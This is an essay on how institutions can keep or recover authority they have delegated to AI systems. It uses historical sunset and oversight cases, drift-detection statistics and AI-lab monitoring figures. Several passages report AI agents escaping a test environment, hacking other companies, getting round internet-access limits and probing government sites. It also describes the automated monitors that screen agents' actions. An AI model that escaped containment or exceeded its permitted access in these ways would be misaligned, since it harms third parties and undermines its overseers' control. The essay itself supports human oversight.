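On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They said the companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The full text is in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a newsletter article that strongly endorses the statement.

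This is strong evidence for Jedlička's view, because many of the objectors were building the technology. The signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, and both companies endorsed the statement. By one count, about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI laboratory signed it, including almost 10% of Anthropic's.

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories wanted the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In this report's terms, they thought the means were missing and wanted someone to build them in time.

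A drift can itself lead people to resist if they object to having delegated too much. But if they object only when something goes visibly wrong, a drift that causes no accidents may meet no resistance.

The statement gives the automation of research as its reason and mentions no accident. But it came a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the statement as a response to that incident. One signatory from OpenAI wrote that recent events had shown that more work was needed to make AI systems behave as intended.

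An earlier episode helps to separate the two causes. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic had called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, several weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. It reported at the same time that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic later gave this research as its reason for supporting the July statement. So growing delegation seems to have been enough to start the objections, and the hacking probably brought in more people and made them more urgent. (Anthropic had also alarmed the government in April, by revealing that an unreleased model could find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software, so even June was not entirely free of frightening news.)

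The decisions to stop work look different, because specific incidents seem to have prompted them. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its model training. OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got round limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India, or after agents probed U.S. government sites, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, so an incident probably prompted those decisions too.

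In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws also responded to incidents, calling the models' behaviour a "warning shot" and urging the companies to slow down together.

In these few cases, people worried about delegation asked for preparations, and companies stopped work after a breach. This difference is unsurprising, because a breach has a date, a victim and a particular system to switch off. The cases don't fairly test whether worry about delegation could stop anything, since the signatories' complaint was that no company could slow down alone. The signatories were also objecting early, while they could still do the research themselves, whereas the treaty board's member is objecting after eight years of transfers.

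### How Congress got its own budget figures

Legislatures have sometimes recovered abilities they had let lapse. A 1921 law required the US President to draft the national budget, and for half a century Congress relied largely on the President's officials for the overall figures. Its committees could still examine particular programmes, but Congress had no regular way of deciding total government spending.

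Richard Nixon turned this weakness into a fight. He blamed Congress for excessive spending and refused to spend some of the money it had voted, a practice called impoundment. In 1972 Congress passed a clean-water law over his veto. He then ordered officials to release no more than $5 billion of the $11 billion it provided for the first two years. (The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Train v. City of New York* (1975) that the law did not allow this.)

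Congress responded with the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which passed the Senate by 75 votes to none and the House by 401 to 6. Under the act, a president who wanted to cancel spending had to ask Congress, and had to release the money if Congress did not agree within 45 days of session. It also gave each house a budget committee and created the Congressional Budget Office, whose economists supply Congress with its own forecasts.

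Nixon signed the act in July 1974 and resigned four weeks later over the Watergate scandal. His resignation alone would not have given Congress any economists. The new office was a better remedy for Congress's gradual loss of authority, because it restored Congress's ability to analyze the budget for itself and kept working under presidents who had never impounded funds.

But Congress made this change only when Nixon used his position against it. For decades before that, it had depended on the executive's figures without making a comparable effort to change that. The quarrel gave members of both parties something definite to resist, and by 1974 Nixon was too weak to stop them. A less confrontational president with the same advantage in expertise might have kept that advantage much longer.

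Congress could also hire the people it needed, because many economists in universities and research institutes knew how to analyse a budget. The treaty agency would find hiring harder if every other employer of arms-control analysts had also switched to AI.

The budget office that the act created still exists, but the act's limits on impoundment need somebody to enforce them. In January 2020, GAO found that the Trump administration had broken the act by withholding military aid to Ukraine, but the administration had already released the aid four months earlier.

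### The German voting machines

Germany took vote counting back from machines without any such fight. In the 2005 federal election, about two million of some 48 million voters used electronic voting machines, which their towns had adopted to count votes faster and with less work. Voters pressed buttons, and the machine stored their votes in its memory and produced the totals at the end of the day. No one could recount the votes by hand because there were no paper ballots.

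Two voters, a father and son, objected. When the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, rejected their complaints, they went to the Federal Constitutional Court. In March 2009 the Court ruled that the use of these machines had been unconstitutional. It held that elections in a democracy must be public, so citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without special technical knowledge. Anyone can watch a paper count, but with the machines even the officials in charge had to trust the software. The Court did not accept official testing of sample machines as a substitute, because citizens would then have to trust the testers.

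The Court found no sign that the machines had malfunctioned or that anyone had tampered with them in 2005, and it let the election result stand. Electronic voting might still be acceptable if the machine also kept a record that voters could check for themselves, such as a paper slip.

The decisive difference from 1974 is that the judges only had to decide whether an ordinary person could check what the machines did. They did not have to find an encroachment, a culprit or even a mistake. Even a perfectly accurate machine that nobody had rigged would have failed this test if an ordinary person could not check it, which is why the test could work against a loss of authority that nobody drives.

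German procedure also helped, because the two men did not have to show that the machines had harmed them. Any voter could contest an election, and a voter whose complaint the Bundestag had rejected could go to the Court if a hundred other voters joined him. In contrast, the six members of Congress who challenged the President's power to cancel spending lost in 1997 because they had suffered no personal injury. The German procedure still depended on someone caring enough to use it, and the case took more than three years.

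The ruling has a drawback, since the machines may have been quicker and perhaps more accurate than tired volunteers. Its standard would also be far too strict for most public work. Nobody without training can judge a satellite image of a weapons site, whether a person or an AI system has examined it first. The treaty agency would need a weaker rule, for example that its own staff must be able to check each finding without the supplier's help. Under such a rule, the member with the minutes could have made a definite complaint before anything went wrong.

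Germany could also obey the ruling easily. More than nine in ten voters had used paper in 2005, so the country still had the ballots, the boxes and volunteers who knew how to count. The towns that had bought machines went back to paper at the next federal election, in September 2009. If the whole country had switched to machines a generation earlier, the Court could have issued the same judgment, but officials would have had to relearn how to run a paper election before they could comply.

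## Powers that lapse unless someone renews them

The treaty board's member came across the old minutes only in the ninth year, and she might never have looked at them. If the board had limited its first transfer to two years, the decisions would have returned to the board unless it voted to renew the grant. The question of renewal would have come up on schedule, even if nobody had noticed a loss or felt injured.

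A default lapse is a rule under which a power ends on a set date unless someone renews it. Like an election, it is a check triggered by a date. But voters in an election choose who will hold a set of powers, whereas a default lapse makes people decide whether a particular power should exist.

### When people disagree or do nothing

Making a power lapse by default also changes which side needs a new law. Suppose the U.S. House, the Senate and the president each want some power either to continue or to end, and that a new law needs all three to agree (ignoring veto overrides). If Congress granted the power permanently, it continues unless all three want it to end, whereas a two-year grant lapses unless all three want it to continue.

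The permanent power survives in seven of the eight possible combinations of views, and the temporary power survives in only one. In the six combinations where views are split, the result depends entirely on what happens by default.

The combinations are not equally likely, since the three often agree. But the same reasoning applies to people who are busy or have no opinion. Their inaction helps to keep a permanent power in place, whereas it helps to end a power that lapses by default. This matters because a drift of authority depends on people never getting round to objecting.

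### Armies on short terms

Before 1689, the English Crown had little power to punish soldiers for desertion in peacetime, because they were subject to the ordinary courts. In the spring of 1689, a regiment mutinied when ordered to the Netherlands. Parliament quickly passed the first Mutiny Act, which let military courts punish mutiny and desertion with death, but only for about seven months. Parliament then kept renewing the power, usually for a year at a time.

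The Bill of Rights of the same year made it illegal to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. The short terms of the Mutiny Acts helped enforce the ban, because a king who stopped calling Parliament would soon have had an army he could not lawfully discipline.

Parliament let the law on military discipline lapse for several years from 1698, when the country was at peace and the army was small. In later centuries renewal became routine, and nobody expected a lapse. Parliament still has to renew the law, now with a full act every five years.

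The U.S. Constitution uses the same device. Congress may raise armies but may not fund them for more than two years at a time. Hamilton explained in *The Federalist 26* that legislators would have to reconsider whether to keep an army at least that often and declare their view "by a formal vote in the face of their constituents". He expected the party out of power to attack the majority's plans whenever the question came up.

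Hamilton was still thinking of usurpers when he argued that a plot to overthrow liberty with an army would take years to mature and could hardly survive so many votes. But the deadline arrives whether or not there is a plot, so it would work equally well against an army that had simply grown larger than anyone intended. The deadline's weakness is that Congress can no longer seriously consider having no army, so the vote is mainly a chance to change the army's size or equipment.

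### Jefferson's nineteen years

In a letter to Madison from Paris on 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution, law and public debt should end after about 19 years. He held that the earth belongs to the living and that one generation has no right to bind the next. He calculated from French mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, after which a majority of those who could have agreed to a law would be gone.

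He anticipated the objection that a later generation can always repeal a law it dislikes. He wrote that this would be a good answer if a majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction, but that no form of government makes this possible. Factions capture legislatures, representation is unequal, and every proposal faces obstacles. He concluded that a law with an end date is "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal". His reasoning is the same as in the argument about the eight combinations, but without the arithmetic.

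Madison replied on 4 February 1790 that a government remade so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and that the country might be left for a time with no government. He added that the dead could fairly leave obligations to the living, who inherit the benefits. A generation that borrows to repel an invasion does so partly for its descendants, and 19 years may be too short to repay the debt.

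Madison's most practical objection to Jefferson's plan was about uncertainty. Most property rights depend on laws. If all these laws were due to expire together, people would fight over which to revive, property would lose value as the date approached, and steady work would seem less worthwhile. Madison preferred to assume that people tacitly agree to a law unless they object to it. He admitted that this assumption could be dangerous, but thought good government could control that danger more easily than it could fix the problems with Jefferson's plan.

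Madison's objection is convincing for laws that people use to plan their lives. A family that buys a house needs to know that it will still own the house in 20 years. The objection has less force against an end date on one official's power to make new decisions, as long as earlier decisions remain valid. Silence is also poor evidence that people agree to a gradual loss of authority, since they may not have noticed it.

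### Emergencies that presidents renew

In 1976, Congress tried to make powers lapse by default on a large scale. A Senate committee formed in 1973 had found four outdated national emergencies still in force, as the journalist Becky Little recounts. President Franklin Roosevelt had declared the oldest during the bank failures of 1933. Hundreds of laws gave presidents extra powers during an emergency, and nobody had been required to check whether these emergencies were over.

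The National Emergencies Act ended the powers that depended on the old emergencies and set rules for new emergencies. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice in the last 90 days that it continues. Every six months, each house of Congress is supposed to meet to consider a vote on ending it. Under the original act, Congress could end an emergency by a majority vote of both houses, which the president could not veto.

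So the act had two dates, but only the president's inaction would make a power lapse. If Congress did nothing, the emergency continued. Congress therefore had to act to end a power it had granted, while the president could renew it by issuing a brief notice.

The U.S. Supreme Court then took away much of Congress's power to end emergencies. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), immigration officials had allowed a former student, Jagdish Chadha, to stay in the country, and the House had voted to overrule them. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. That reasoning also barred Congress from ending an emergency without the president, so in 1985 it amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

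The change affects the outcome in only one of the eight combinations, when the president wants to keep an emergency and majorities in both houses want to end it. This is also the case in which Congress most needs a check. The original act would have ended the emergency, but the amended act lets it continue unless two thirds of each house vote to end it.

Congress also ignored the six-monthly meetings for decades. Opponents of President Reagan's embargo on Nicaragua argued in court that the emergency behind it had ended because Congress had not met to consider it. In *Beacon Products Corp. v. Reagan* (1987), a federal appeals court disagreed. It read the act as giving members who wanted to end an emergency a chance to force a vote, rather than requiring the others to vote to keep it.

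The first real test came in 2019, when President Trump declared an emergency to get money for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. Both houses voted to end the emergency, by 245 to 182 in the House and 59 to 41 in the Senate. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Congress ended the Covid emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end it a month later.

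The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, updated in June 2026, shows 44 renewed emergencies still in effect. Of these, 24 were more than ten years old, and 12 were more than twenty. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, an article in the newsletter The Preamble, puts the full total at 48, which is higher because a new emergency needs no renewal in its first year.

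Some entries in the list suggest that renewal has become a habit. In 2014 President Obama ended the main provisions of an emergency about Iraqi assets but left the emergency in place, and presidents were still renewing it in May 2026. In March 2026, a month after the Supreme Court ruled against his emergency tariffs, President Trump renewed the trade-deficit emergency he had based most of them on.

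Emergencies occasionally end because nobody renews them. No president seems to have renewed the 2009 swine flu emergency, so it should have ended a year later. But when an emergency over Russian uranium expired in 2013, the president had already declared a new one that protected the same property. An emergency about Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018, because the previous renewal had come early and the next one came late. It is still listed as a current emergency, with a renewal in March 2026.

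A reasonable defence is that most of the old emergencies support economic sanctions, and Congress might well vote to keep many of them. Their age shows that nobody outside the presidency has had to decide whether to continue them, but it does not by itself show that they are bad policy. WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* quotes a specialist who says Congress gave presidents these powers "with very few safeguards built in".

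### Agencies with an end date in Texas

Texas has used a more demanding version since 1977. Most state agencies there cease to exist on a set date unless the legislature passes a law to continue them, usually for another twelve years. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public first reviews each agency. The agency must submit a self-evaluation, the commission's staff investigate it for months, and anyone can speak at a public hearing. The commission then recommends keeping, changing or abolishing the agency. An agency that isn't renewed has a year to close down.

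Here legislators, rather than the agencies themselves, decide whether to renew an agency's powers, and they can read the commission's review before they vote. The commission says legislators have abolished more than 80 agencies since it began, over half of them by moving the work elsewhere, and that its reviews have gained the state about $1 billion.

Critics point out that many of the abolished agencies were small or had little left to do. The savings estimates are also the commission's own and are based largely on forecasts made at the time of each review, so they don't show what would have happened without the review. A review also gives the industries an agency regulates a good opportunity to lobby for weaker rules. About three dozen states passed similar laws around 1980, and several later gave them up, partly because careful reviews took so much work.

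Texas also shows that an end date can give a politician leverage when a lapse would be intolerable. The legislature's regular session in 2017 ended without passing a bill to continue the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the state senate, had been using the bill to press for a special session, where he wanted to pass unrelated bills on property taxes and on which toilets transgender people could use. The governor called the session, and legislators saved the board. The end date did little to test the board, since nobody had seriously proposed that Texas stop licensing doctors.

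### A surveillance power that did lapse

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has probably had the most closely watched end date in American law. It lets intelligence agencies use American companies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. When those foreigners exchange messages with Americans, the agencies get the Americans' messages too, and the FBI can search for them without a warrant.

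Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 with an end date, and set a new date each time it renewed the section. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that most changes to the section have come through these renewals. In the 2024 renewal, Congress required FBI staff to take yearly training and get approval before searching for an American's messages, and required annual reports on how many such searches the FBI makes.

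These searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to FBI figures cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The 2024 law cannot explain the whole drop, because it mostly turned the FBI's existing approval procedures into legal requirements. But the threat of a lapse gave the FBI a good reason to behave well before each vote.

An end date gives Congress a chance to expand a power as well as limit it, because supporters can ask for more when the power comes up for renewal. In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026) objected that the 2024 law had greatly widened the range of American companies and organisations that the government could compel to help.

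The official count of searches may not be reliable evidence either. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an article strongly critical of the programme, describes a secret court ruling on tools that let agencies filter a broad search down to particular people. The court reportedly criticised agencies for using these tools to look up Americans without logging the searches, so they would not appear in the annual count. Meanwhile, the FBI's director was telling Congress that more than 99% of the bureau's searches followed the rules. Both claims could be true if the 99% covers only logged searches.

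In April 2026 the House passed a three-year renewal of Section 702, but attached it to a bill that also banned a central bank digital currency. The Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, according to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* in the newsletter Banner and Backbone. Efforts to pass a temporary extension also failed, with members of both parties voting against it, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

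Objections to surveillance only partly explain the lapse. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democrats had opposed an extension since President Trump announced that Bill Pulte, a housing official, would oversee the intelligence agencies. Other members wanted a warrant requirement. Because the authority would expire unless Congress renewed it, members with quite different objections did not have to agree on what they wanted instead.

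The collection continued despite the lapse. The surveillance court approves the programme for a year at a time and had last done so in March. Under the law's transition rules, the court's orders stay in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). One estimate puts the expiry date at 17 March 2027. The Director of National Intelligence testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected.

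The delay may have helped the lapse happen. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Members might have been much less willing to vote no if the information would have stopped that night. But the delay postpones the real test until March, when the government would have to seek an individual court order for nearly every target. It had almost 350,000 targets in 2025.

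A week before the lapse, the chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Officials who depend heavily on a power may respond to its end date by looking for another legal basis for it.

In November supporters hoped to add a renewal to the annual defence bill. Democrats had just won both houses, and Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the programme, urged Republicans to act before the new Congress met. He predicted that the new Congress would pass "a very different 702", according to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026). More than 25 civil society groups objected that members would have to accept or reject the whole defence bill, without a separate vote on warrants. Congress had used the defence bill this way before,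 and it was among the laws that set the April 2024 end date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* (2024). As of 18 November 2026, negotiators had not settled whether the new bill would include a renewal.

### What makes a lapse work

These cases differ in who must renew the power, what evidence the renewer needs, whether a lapse would be tolerable, and whether the renewal is bundled with something else.

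| | Who must renew | Evidence required | Could people live with a lapse? | Bundled with other matters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutiny Acts | Parliament, which did not command the army | None | Yes in 1698, hardly in later centuries | Usually a separate act |
| National emergencies | The president, who holds the power | A notice that the emergency continues | Often | No |
| Texas agencies | The legislature | A long review and a public hearing | Yes for small agencies, no for the Medical Board | Sometimes used as leverage |
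| Section 702 | Congress and the president | Yearly figures and audits | Yes until March 2027, then unclear | Often |

No single feature is enough to make a lapse a credible threat. Presidents renew each emergency separately, but that achieves little because they are renewing their own powers. Texas has the best evidence and an independent body to review it, but the Medical Board still became a bargaining chip. The threat is credible only if the people who must renew the power would sometimes rather lose it than keep it unchanged.

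That condition can be written simply. Let H be the harm they expect if they renew the power on its present terms, and D the harm they expect if it lapses. They should refuse to renew it only if

H > D

At the start of a delegation, D is usually small, because somebody was doing the work until recently. It grows as people come to depend on the delegate. Suppose that at the treaty agency H stays at 20, while D is 5 after two years and 60 after eight. The board should refuse renewal after two years but grant it after eight, though the AI systems are no better or safer than before. The later renewal still happens on schedule, but it is only a formality.

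### An end date for the treaty agency's AI systems

Suppose the agency decides in its ninth year to put an end date on the whole grant. If the grant lapsed, the board would regain 81% of its original decisions on the same day and have hardly any staff to make them. Everyone, including the supplier, knows this, so nobody would take the date seriously.

The agency would have done better to give each quarterly transfer its own two-year term from the start. By the ninth year, the grants due for renewal in any quarter would cover between 8% and 12% of the original decisions. The board could refuse to renew one of them without stopping the agency's work, provided it still had people who could do that part of the work.

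But if the grants lapse on separate dates, the board could again miss the total share of decisions that the AI systems make, by renewing the grants one at a time. It would therefore need another rule as well. For example, all the grants could lapse unless the board also voted every two years on that total, compared with the share at the beginning.

The agency could also choose in advance what happens after a lapse. If Section 702 lapses, an older procedure with individual court orders applies, which is slower but already exists in law. The agency could similarly have human inspectors examine only the most serious cases until the board decides what to do. Findings already made would remain valid, which would answer much of Madison's worry about uncertainty, since governments that had disarmed because of a finding could still rely on it. A wind-down period of a few months would also help, but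 only if the agency used the time to prepare.

It also matters who votes on renewal. If the board votes, it is deciding whether to give itself more work. If the AI systems draft the director's case for renewal, the delegate is effectively asking for its own extension, and a busy board may give the request no more thought than presidents seem to give their notices. The governments that signed the treaty would be better placed to decide. They like quick findings, but they gain nothing from the board's lighter workload, and some have reason to worry that the systems might wrongly clear a rival.

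The governments would need better evidence than the share of drafts the board accepted, because the board accepted most of them without looking at them. At a minimum, the governments should see how many drafts a person checked independently and what those checks found.

Finally, the renewal should not be part of the agency's annual budget. If it were, a government with doubts about the AI systems could vote against them only by voting to stop all inspections. Most governments would approve the budget, and the agency could report that its members had unanimously renewed the grant.

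## Measuring who decides, and practising the power to decide

Before voting on whether to renew the AI systems' powers, the governments would want to know how much real authority the board had lost since the last vote, and whether it could manage if they voted no. A gauge that adds up small losses would help them measure the lost authority. Making the board do some of its work without the AI systems would show whether it could manage, and would keep it in practice. Both could start without anyone suspecting or accusing anyone.

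### Adding up small losses

In the 1920s the American physicist Walter Shewhart devised a chart to help factories detect small changes in figures that also vary by chance. An inspector plots each reading and draws limits on either side of the normal level, usually three standard deviations away. (A standard deviation measures how far readings typically stray from their average.) If a reading falls outside the limits, somebody looks for a cause. A steady process produces such a reading by chance about once in every 370 readings, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*.

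A basic Shewhart chart judges each reading alone. Unless the factory adds rules about runs, ten slightly low readings in a row set off no alarm, even though together they are much better evidence of a change than any one of them. This is why such charts are not sensitive to small shifts, as *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* points out.

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total instead:

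S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is how much worse reading t is than the normal level, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when the sum S goes above a chosen limit, h. A reading that is worse than normal by more than k raises the sum, and any other reading lowers it. The sum can't fall below zero, so a good year can't offset a later decline.

Someone has to decide in advance on the smallest shift worth catching. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that among charts that give false alarms equally often, the one with k set to half that shift detects it soonest.

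The statistics handbook of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology compares how quickly the two methods detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation. A Shewhart chart takes about 44 readings on average to sound an alarm, while a cumulative-sum chart with k at half a standard deviation and h at five takes about 10 and gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly quicker to detect a large, sudden shift, so some factories use both.

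If the treaty board took one reading a quarter, 44 readings would take 11 years and 10 would take two and a half years. Monthly readings would give an answer sooner, but not three times as fast, because each would cover fewer findings and vary more.

These figures are for a sudden shift, but *CUSUM Control Charts*, a guide from the statistical software maker JMP, recommends cumulative sums for gradual drift too. Suppose the treaty board's members at first spend an average of 40 minutes reviewing each finding, and the quarterly average has a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The average then falls by a minute every quarter. With k at 2.5 minutes and h at 25, and ignoring chance variation, the sum grows as follows.

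| Quarter | Average review | Shortfall from 40 minutes | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 minutes | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 37 minutes | 3 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 35 minutes | 5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 33 minutes | 7 | 12.5 |
| 9 | 31 minutes | 9 | 24.5 |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 10 | 32 (alarm) |

The alarm sounds in the tenth quarter. A Shewhart chart's lower limit would be 25 minutes, which the average doesn't reach until the fifteenth.

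When an alarm sounds in a factory, engineers fix the machine and reset the sum to zero. If the board reset the sum but fixed nothing, the alarm would sound again three quarters later, because the chart would still compare each reading with the normal level of 40 minutes. Changing that level would be much worse. Suppose that at the end of every year an administrator updates it to the latest quarterly average, which looks routine. The sum then never rises above 2, so no alarm sounds, even though by the end of the ninth year the members are spending 4 minutes on each finding.

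A shorter review isn't necessarily worse, since the members may have learned to work faster or the drafts may have become clearer. An alarm only means that somebody should find out why reviews got shorter. To do that, they need a record of what reviews were like at the beginning, which an agency won't have if it starts measuring in the ninth year.

### What the board should count

The most obvious measure, how often people overrule the AI systems, depends on both how often they check the systems' work and how often they disagree with the work they check. The overseer in the earlier example overruled her good delegate less often only because she was checking less. The agency should therefore record how many drafts its members examined as well as how many they rejected.

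Better still, analysts could examine a random sample of cases before they see the AI systems' drafts. The agency could then record how often the analysts' answers differ from the drafts, how often the difference changes the final decision, and which answer turned out to be right. If human review changes nothing for years, either the drafts are excellent or the reviewers are approving them without real scrutiny.

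Time per review can help tell which, especially when reviewers are under pressure to hurry. At Anthropic, Claude now writes code so fast that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A company in that position can hire more reviewers or find better tools, but the quickest way to clear the queue is to spend less time on each review.

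The agency could also test whether a member can explain her decisions. A week after she approves a finding, an examiner could ask her to say, without looking at the file, which evidence convinced her and what would have changed her mind. The examiner should also ask about something that was in the images but not in the AI systems' summary, because otherwise she could pass by remembering the summary.

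*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar measures for companies that use AI to build AI. It suggests tracking the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. It also distinguishes the oversight people achieve from the oversight they are capable of, since a company with plenty of skilled reviewers may decide not to use them.

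The gap can grow even if people work as hard as ever, for instance because AI systems produce more code to check or each decision has larger consequences. It can shrink while AI does more of the work, if the systems make fewer errors or give people better tools for finding them. Measuring how much AI does is therefore not enough to tell whether people are losing control.

Chan and colleagues suggest 14 measures. The easier ones include asking staff how AI influenced major decisions, recording how researchers spend their time, and listing what AI systems may do without anyone's approval. A harder one is comparing how many defects remain in past AI work after different amounts of review. This comparison can mislead if people review the riskiest work most carefully, because that work may still contain more defects than the rest, and review will look useless. A company could avoid this by choosing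 at random which work gets closer review.

### Measuring influence over a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues also want to measure human influence over the economy, culture and the state. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of national output separately from labour and capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. Their cultural indicators include how much widely read or watched material people still create, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI have become.

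The political indicators are closest to the treaty board's problem. Kulveit and colleagues propose recording the complexity of legislation, how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes, and the part AI plays in courts, policymaking and the security services. They use complexity as a rough measure of whether people can understand the laws, but laws can grow longer for reasons unrelated to AI.

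The influence of democratic mechanisms would be the best indicator if somebody could measure it, because it concerns what happens when people want something different. Kulveit and colleagues do not give a method for measuring it. A researcher might find cases where public opinion changed sharply and check whether policy followed. Such a study would be difficult, since AI might be changing people's opinions as well as the government's response to them.

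They admit that researchers often lack an outside reference point for judging how well a society serves human interests. They leave open where the dangerous thresholds are, and how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. A cumulative sum can't be used to settle either question. It can show that a figure has moved far from its earlier level, but somebody still has to decide whether that level was good.

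### Anthropic's index of its own automation

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing a measurement of this kind, a prototype it calls its R&D Automation Index. Anthropic said that, by this measure, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does it with no human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

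A rise of 25 percentage points in six months is easy to notice without a cumulative sum. The index would be more valuable if later rises were small, provided that Anthropic kept publishing comparable figures.

Keeping these measurements comparable may be hard, because Anthropic had its own AI models rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A newer model might also rate the same records differently. People could rate a fixed sample of old work, and Anthropic could have each new model rate the same sample. Any change in the sample's score would then have to come from the rater.

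The index also measures how much work Claude does, which is different from how much people still decide. Work at AL4 could have a supervisor who studies every result or one who never opens any. Either supervisor might keep all the important choices or leave them to Claude.

Anthropic's monitoring figures are more informative about supervision. About 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened, and over the month it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 of more than a billion. A separate automated system checks the agents' transcripts afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

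Business Today adds that the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so a person sees about one in every one or two million by this route. Staff also see agents' work in other ways, such as reviewing code, and nearly all of the transcripts may be harmless. But the proportion that people see is worth tracking, because it would halve if the number of transcripts doubled and people still saw 50 a week.

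Outsiders can check some of this. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a survey of how staff used its model. METR thought the results gave little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size and wording, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

In November METR published a study based on Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies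 speed up. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own employees have, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

### Planting errors for people to find

Many airports test their baggage screeners during ordinary work with a method called threat image projection. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a gun, a knife or a bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener stops the bag or lets it through, the machine displays a message telling him that the weapon was a test and whether he caught it. Supervisors learn how many of these weapons their screeners catch, and screeners get quick feedback that they would almost never get from real bombs.

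In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger studied when supervisors can use these results to judge individual screeners. They concluded that a supervisor needs many results for each person and a large, representative collection of threats. Some threats are much harder to see than others, because of the angle or because something else in the bag covers them, so a screener who happened to get the easy ones would look better than he was.

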